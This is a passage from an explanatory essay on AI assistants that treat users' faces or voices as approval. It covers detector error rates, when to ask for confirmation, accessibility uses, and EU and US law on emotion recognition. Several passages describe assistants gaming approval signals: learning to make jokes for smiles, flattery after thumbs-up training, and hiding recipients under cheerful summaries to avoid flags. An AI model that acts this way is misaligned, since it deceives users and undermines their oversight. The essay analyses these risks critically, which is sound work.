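The assistant could get more smiles by no longer proposing unwanted emails. If all 1,000 emails were wanted, the total would rise by 15 to 600. Alternatively, it could introduce each draft with a small joke. If the joke made an extra 10% of all users smile, the total would rise by 100 to 685, but the 50 unwanted emails would still be there. Training would favour the joke because it adds more than six times as many smiles. The assistant would only have to repeat what had been rewarded, without any intention to deceive.

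Li and colleagues describe a related, older experiment in which Bradley Knox and colleagues made software perform worse whenever its human trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the software ended up less skilled, so getting a bigger reaction from people can be a different goal from doing what they want.

Whether reading approval from a face or voice causes problems depends on the product. Some researchers have used laughter and smiles to reward joke-telling robots, whose purpose is to make people laugh. Goren Gordon and colleagues tested a robot tutor with 34 preschool children for two months, rewarding it based on how happy and engaged the children's faces looked. This is riskier, because a child may look happiest when the exercises are too easy.

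There is evidence that training on approval can go wrong, but it comes from text chat, not from systems that read faces or voices. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the training reward. It later concluded that the update's changes, taken together, had weakened the part of the reward that limited flattery.

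Applying that lesson to faces is an inference, and reading faces could make flattery either more or less likely. Users produce far more expressions than clicks and can't easily withhold them, so an assistant would have many more chances to learn what makes them smile. But someone might click "thumbs up" out of politeness while looking bored, and software that noticed the boredom could detect flattery that the click would have rewarded. That would work only if the software could tell a bored face from a concentrating one, which is hard in natural settings.

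In its announcements, Hume suggests that developers use its measurements in reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and advises them to check their results against representative human ratings. Those ratings would show only whether listeners hear approval, which users may not have given. Hume made a better suggestion for an AI tutor in its older FAQ, which was to use the measures of expression that predict students' performance and well-being. For an email assistant, the equivalent would be to check an hour later whether users who smiled still wanted the email sent, after they had read all of it.

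Developers also have a practical reason not to use an objection detector to train the assistant. An assistant rewarded for avoiding the detector's flags can do so by proposing better actions, or by presenting bad ones so that users don't frown, perhaps by hiding the list of recipients under a cheerful summary. The detector would then miss more objections than it did in testing.

### A thousand actions

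Much depends on what the assistant does with the detector's output. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant proposes 1,000 actions and users don't want 50 of them. A detector for signs of objection, with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, would flag 35 of the unwanted actions and 190 of the wanted ones. It would miss the other 15 unwanted actions.

This is close to how well Li and colleagues' network did with visitors who were competing with their families and knew that their faces counted. For visitors who were not competing and did not know that their faces counted, it recognised 69% of "bad" presses and 62% of "good" ones. A detector with those rates would flag about the same number of unwanted actions, but 361 wanted ones.

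Suppose also that 200 of the actions are irreversible, such as sending an email or making a payment, and that 10 of these are unwanted. The other 800, such as renaming a file or saving a draft, are easy to undo, and 40 of these are unwanted. The figures in the table hold if the detector is equally accurate for both groups and people answer every question correctly.

| What the assistant does | Questions | Unwanted irreversible acts | Unwanted reversible acts | Wanted acts refused |
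|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without checking | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Acts if there is no flag, refuses if there is | 0 | 3 | 12 | 190 |
| Acts if there is no flag, asks if there is | 225 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Always asks before irreversible acts, never otherwise | 200 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Always asks before irreversible acts, and asks about the rest if there is a flag | 380 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Asks before everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

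Using the detector to authorise actions, as in the second row, spares users from answering questions, but it refuses a fifth of the actions they want, and three people still lose money or send an email they would have stopped. Asking users about flagged actions instead of refusing them fixes the first problem but doesn't help those three people, because the detector didn't flag their actions.

Always asking before irreversible actions needs no camera, takes 25 fewer questions than asking about every flag, and prevents all ten of the worst mistakes. It does leave 40 unwanted changes for users to notice and undo. Adding a detector that prompts questions could cut these to 12, but users would have to answer another 180 questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how annoying it is to undo a change such as a renamed file, and many people would probably prefer an undo button to the extra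 questions.

Sensitivity can also differ between users. A detector with an average sensitivity of 70% might catch nearly every objection from expressive people and almost none from people whose faces move little because of Parkinson's disease. If the assistant always asks before a payment, both groups get the same protection.

### When questions stop working

The bottom row of the table looks perfect only because of the assumption that people answer correctly. An assistant that asks 1,000 questions, 950 of them unnecessary, teaches its user to press "yes" without reading, so the questions interrupt her without protecting her.

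A small calculation shows when constant questions become worse than occasional ones. Say that users stop a share *a* of unwanted actions when the assistant asks about everything, and a larger share *b* when it asks only about flagged actions. Asking about everything then stops 50*a* unwanted actions, and asking about flags stops 35*b*. Constant questions do worse if

*a* < 0.7*b*

If people caught 90% of unwanted actions when asked occasionally, asking constantly would become the worse policy once it made them catch fewer than 63%. This is the best argument for using a detector with people who can answer for themselves. The detector may be unreliable at recognizing approval, but it could help people focus their limited attention on the actions most likely to be wrong.

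Other information may be a better guide to when the assistant should ask the user a question. The assistant can check whether an email is going to 400 people instead of one, whether the user has paid this account before, or whether a command deletes files, and none of these facts depends on anyone's mood. A developer who wants fewer questions could start with them and add the face or voice only if it improved the choice of questions in a fair test.

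Developers can also make questions less burdensome and more useful. "Send this to all 412 customers?" is better than "Shall I go ahead?" because a user who says yes to the first question knows what she is approving. If the user is happy to decide some things in advance, standing permissions reduce the number of questions. For example, she might let the assistant accept meetings with colleagues but not with clients. Schlund and colleagues found, in a study of requests for people's phones, that giving people the words to refuse can make them feel freer to do so. A button marked "Not yet, let me edit it" gives users those words.

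A short delay before an email is sent gives the user time to stop it. Google's live voice service already lets users stop some actions by speaking. According to its guide, when the system detects the user talking over the model, it cancels the reply and discards any pending calls to other software. It doesn't have to decide whether she sounds angry or amused. A cough may sometimes stop an action she wanted, but as with a patient who pulls her arm away, pausing by mistake usually does less harm than wrongly assuming she has agreed.

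### People who struggle to speak or type

The case for reading reactions is strongest when answering a question takes a lot of effort. Someone with a severe motor impairment may need half a minute to select one word with her eyes. If her assistant asks for typed confirmation ten times an hour, she spends five minutes of each hour answering it. Stopping when she winces could save her a great deal of effort, and ignoring her face because the evidence is imperfect would leave her worse off.

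Li and colleagues describe a system by Vivek Veeriah and colleagues that learned from a user's facial expressions how they wanted a gripping device to behave. In a preliminary test, the system adapted quickly when the user's preferences changed, and the expressions reduced the amount of explicit feedback it needed. The test had a single, well-trained user, so it can't show how often the method would work. But such a device would also serve a single user, and Cui and colleagues expect software trained on one particular person to do better than software trained on everyone.

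Training the software on the individual is essential when illness or disability affects her face, because a general model is likely to misread her. Recordings labelled with her own answers, or with the help of people who know her well, could be used to train it to recognise what her expressions usually mean. It would need retraining as her condition changed.

The same tools can also help without authorising anything. Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* suggests turning vocal expression into visual indicators, which could tell a deaf person that a caller sounds tense. It also suggests adjusting an assistant's pace to different communication needs. An assistant that slows down when users look confused could help people whose hands are busy, such as someone cooking, and if it misjudges them, they only hear an instruction twice.

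The woman who selects words with her eyes could choose a permission signal that she can make reliably and rarely makes by accident, such as raising her eyebrows twice. The assistant would read out the recipient and amount of a payment, then wait. It would send the money only if she raised her eyebrows twice, so a smile would not count as approval.

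## What do laws and company rules permit?

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates systems that infer emotions much more heavily than systems that only detect movements. For example, a camera that decides whether a user looks pleased is regulated more heavily than one that checks whether she has raised her eyebrows twice.

### What counts as emotion recognition in Europe

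The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which includes measurements of the body and behaviour such as facial movements, voice, heartbeat and typing rhythm. The software doesn't have to identify the person. The recitals (explanatory notes at the start of the Act) list satisfaction as an emotion, so software that scores a user's face for satisfaction with a draft email meets the definition. Software that infers from her voice that she wants to send the email probably does too, because wanting to send it is an intention.

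The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give examples of AI uses that fall inside and outside the Act's prohibitions.

| What the software does | Emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| Judges the mood of a text from its words | No, because words alone are not biometric data |
| Judges someone's mood from how they type | Yes |
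| Detects a smile | No |
| Concludes from the smile that the person is happy | Yes |
| Detects pain or fatigue | No, because these are physical states |
| Finds an angry "attitude" in someone's voice | Yes |

An app like PainChek, which looks only for pain, therefore falls outside the definition, though medical device law still applies to it. The definition would cover software that looked for fear in the same patient's face, even if it measured the same muscles.

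Another recital refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues set for facial expressions. But the legal categories don't closely match how accurate the systems are. The definition covers a voice model even if it is accurate, and excludes software that misreads written sarcasm.

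### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include virtual spaces, temporary sites and job interviews. The ban stops a call centre from tracking anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers'. The Commission's examples of prohibited systems include software that monitors the emotional tone of video meetings, even though its purpose is to help colleagues prevent conflict.

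The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer can't use the medical exception to look for burnout or depression among staff, or to monitor their general stress. The employer could measure stress in someone handling dangerous chemicals if that stress created a specific danger, but couldn't use the results to assess the person's work. A system that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions can also qualify for an exception.

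The law allows people to choose a language-learning app that reads emotions, but it doesn't allow schools to make students use one. Exam software is allowed to track where students look, but not to infer that they are anxious.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes them, but the ban refers only to emotions. The Commission thinks the ban covers both, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that it seems to exclude intentions. On the narrower reading, an employer could use software that infers "she wants to send this" but not "she is happy with this". The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

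### Duties outside work and education

Elsewhere, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. The postponement did not affect the ban in workplaces and education.

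The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a smartwatch as high-risk if it monitors its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate, even if only the wearer sees the results. AI companions that communicate in text are not automatically high-risk, but could become so if they are meant to infer emotions from voice or video calls. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy expected the Commission to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

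Since 2 August 2026, deployers have also had to tell everyone exposed to emotion recognition that it is operating, no later than their first exposure. Deployers are the organisations or people who use a system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest, for example, a pop-up before a computer game that records players' faces. The Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the system is in use, though data protection law may. Giving notice doesn't make an illegal use legal, so the ban still applies to employers who do so.

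### Lie detectors in Europe and the United States

The AI Act separately lists "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk when police or migration authorities use them. The European Commission's help desk gives the example of border guards using AI to analyse a traveller during an airport interview, so a system like iBorderCtrl would be high-risk rather than banned. The help desk says that police software falls outside the polygraph category if it only flags changes in a speaker's pitch or pace, without judging truthfulness. Such software might still count as emotion recognition.

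The United States has no comparable federal law on emotion recognition, but it has restricted lie detectors at work since 1988. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest that employees or applicants take a lie-detector test. The Act defines lie detectors to include polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices used to judge someone's honesty.

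The law exempts government employers and allows private ones to use tests in a few situations. For example, a company investigating a theft may ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to the missing property and the company has a reasonable suspicion that the employee was involved. This exception covers only polygraphs, so the company could not use voice stress analysis instead. The employee may refuse or stop the test.

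An employer's software that labels a worker "frustrated" would probably fall outside this law, because frustration isn't dishonesty. Software that labels her insincere when she says she's fine comes much closer to being covered. However, the law's drafters had physical machines in mind, and its wording doesn't settle whether an AI model is a similar "device".

States can be stricter. California forbids anyone, not just employers, to analyse stress patterns in another person's voice to judge whether they are telling the truth, unless that person has agreed in writing beforehand. Massachusetts bans lie-detector tests in employment and requires job application forms to tell applicants so. The ban covers written tests as well as devices, and it applies even to tests that merely purport to help detect deception or assess honesty, so an employer can't escape it by arguing that its test doesn't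 work.

### Is a scored video interview a lie detector?

In *Baker v. CVS Health*, Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS under the Massachusetts law after applying for a job there and completing a video interview on the recruitment platform HireVue. He alleged that the interview asked about integrity, and that AI analysed applicants' facial expressions, eye contact and voices to help score qualities such as reliability and honesty. He argued that this made the interview a lie-detector test and that CVS had failed to give him the required notice.

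The argument is plausible because the state's definition covers opinions about a person's honesty in general, not just judgements about whether one answer is true. A recruiter could respond that job interviews ordinarily include questions about integrity, and that a suitability score is not a diagnosis of honesty. Much would depend on what the software measured and how the employer used the scores.

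CVS asked the federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Baker could not sue over a missing notice. Judge Patti Saris refused in February 2024. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the decision meant only that the case could continue. The parties settled later that year, and no court decided whether the software was a lie detector.

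HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. In the EU, an employer that used face-analysis software to infer applicants' emotions would now break the workplace ban, whether or not the software also judged their honesty.

### What companies restrict

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion inference from its Face service, which other companies use to build products. It closed the feature to new customers immediately and let existing customers use it until June 2023. Microsoft cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on a definition of emotion, and the difficulty of generalising the link between facial expressions and emotions across regions and groups of people. It kept the technology available for some accessibility tools, such as its Seeing AI app for blind people.

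Amazon continued to offer emotion labels in Rekognition, its image-analysis service, but told customers that the labels describe how a face looks, not what the person feels.

Developers of general-purpose models have mostly restricted particular uses. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies closely follow the European ban. They forbid customers to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy barred customers from tracking a person's emotional state without that person's consent.

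In one case, OpenAI also restricted the model itself. It trained GPT-4o to refuse to guess traits such as intelligence or religious beliefs from a voice, according to the model's 2024 system card, which describes its risks and safeguards. The listed traits did not include emotion. That omission is consistent with how companies sell voice assistants. Google, for example, offers a setting that adapts replies to the user's tone.

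Such a setting is hard to classify under the AI Act because an assistant may speak more gently to someone who sounds upset without producing the label "upset". But the Act's definition depends on a system's purpose, and this setting is meant to adapt to emotion. According to a footnote in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the workplace ban also applies when a company puts technology on the market that can infer emotions, even if that isn't its purpose. Taken literally, that could include many general-purpose multimodal models, which seems broader than the Act's wording.

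### The same assistant at home and at work

Suppose a woman in France says "fine" to a grocery order suggested by her home assistant, which places the order if she sounds pleased. The workplace ban doesn't apply, but the assistant is probably high-risk because it infers an emotion from her voice. If so, the full set of high-risk duties will apply if the maker puts it on the market after 2 December 2027.

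The duty to inform people is less effective at home because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The owner doesn't have to tell a dinner guest that the assistant is analysing the guest's voice. The company might have to tell the guest if it controls how the service operates, which would make it a deployer, and data protection law may also require notice. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation could also apply if the assistant used signs of distress to pressure its owner into buying things.

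Now suppose her employer installs the same assistant on her work laptop, and it drafts an apology to a client. If it infers from her face or voice that she is happy for it to send the email, it appears to break the workplace ban, because sending emails is neither a medical nor a safety purpose. The employer might argue that the software infers only her intention to send the email, but the ban as the Commission reads it would cover that too. The assistant could still analyse her words, or ask her and wait for an answer.

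It is less clear whether the ban covers a freelancer who installs the assistant for herself. The Commission includes self-employment in its account of the workplace, and her use isn't purely personal. But the ban exists mainly because employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, and a freelancer who monitors her own voice has no employer. A court might read the ban more narrowly for that reason.

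In most of the United States, the home assistant would face few specific restrictions unless it claimed to detect lies. If it were used at work, the legal risk would depend heavily on whether it judged its user's mood or her honesty.

### Agreeing to the analysis and agreeing to the act

Permission to analyse a user's voice is separate from permission to act on her behalf, and she can give either without the other. A user who ticks a box that says "Analyse my voice to improve responses" has agreed to the analysis, but not to every email or payment that the assistant later decides she wants. Another user might refuse voice analysis but tell the assistant to send an email.

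When a company relies on consent to process personal data, European data protection law requires that consent to be freely given, specific and informed. The person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. A company therefore couldn't treat an involuntary smile at a camera as consent to switch it on.

The analysis may also be illegal even if the person agrees to it. The AI Act's workplace ban has no exception for employees who consent, and under the US polygraph law, people can't sign away their protections in an employment contract. An employee asked to accept monitoring may feel no freer to refuse than the students whom Sommers and Bohns asked for their phones.

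At home, a user could combine the two permissions by telling the assistant, "If I sound happy with a new file name, rename the file." Her instruction authorises the renaming, and her tone only determines when the assistant does it. She has accepted the risk that the assistant will misread her tone when renaming a file, but she hasn't agreed to let it delete the file or send it to anyone.
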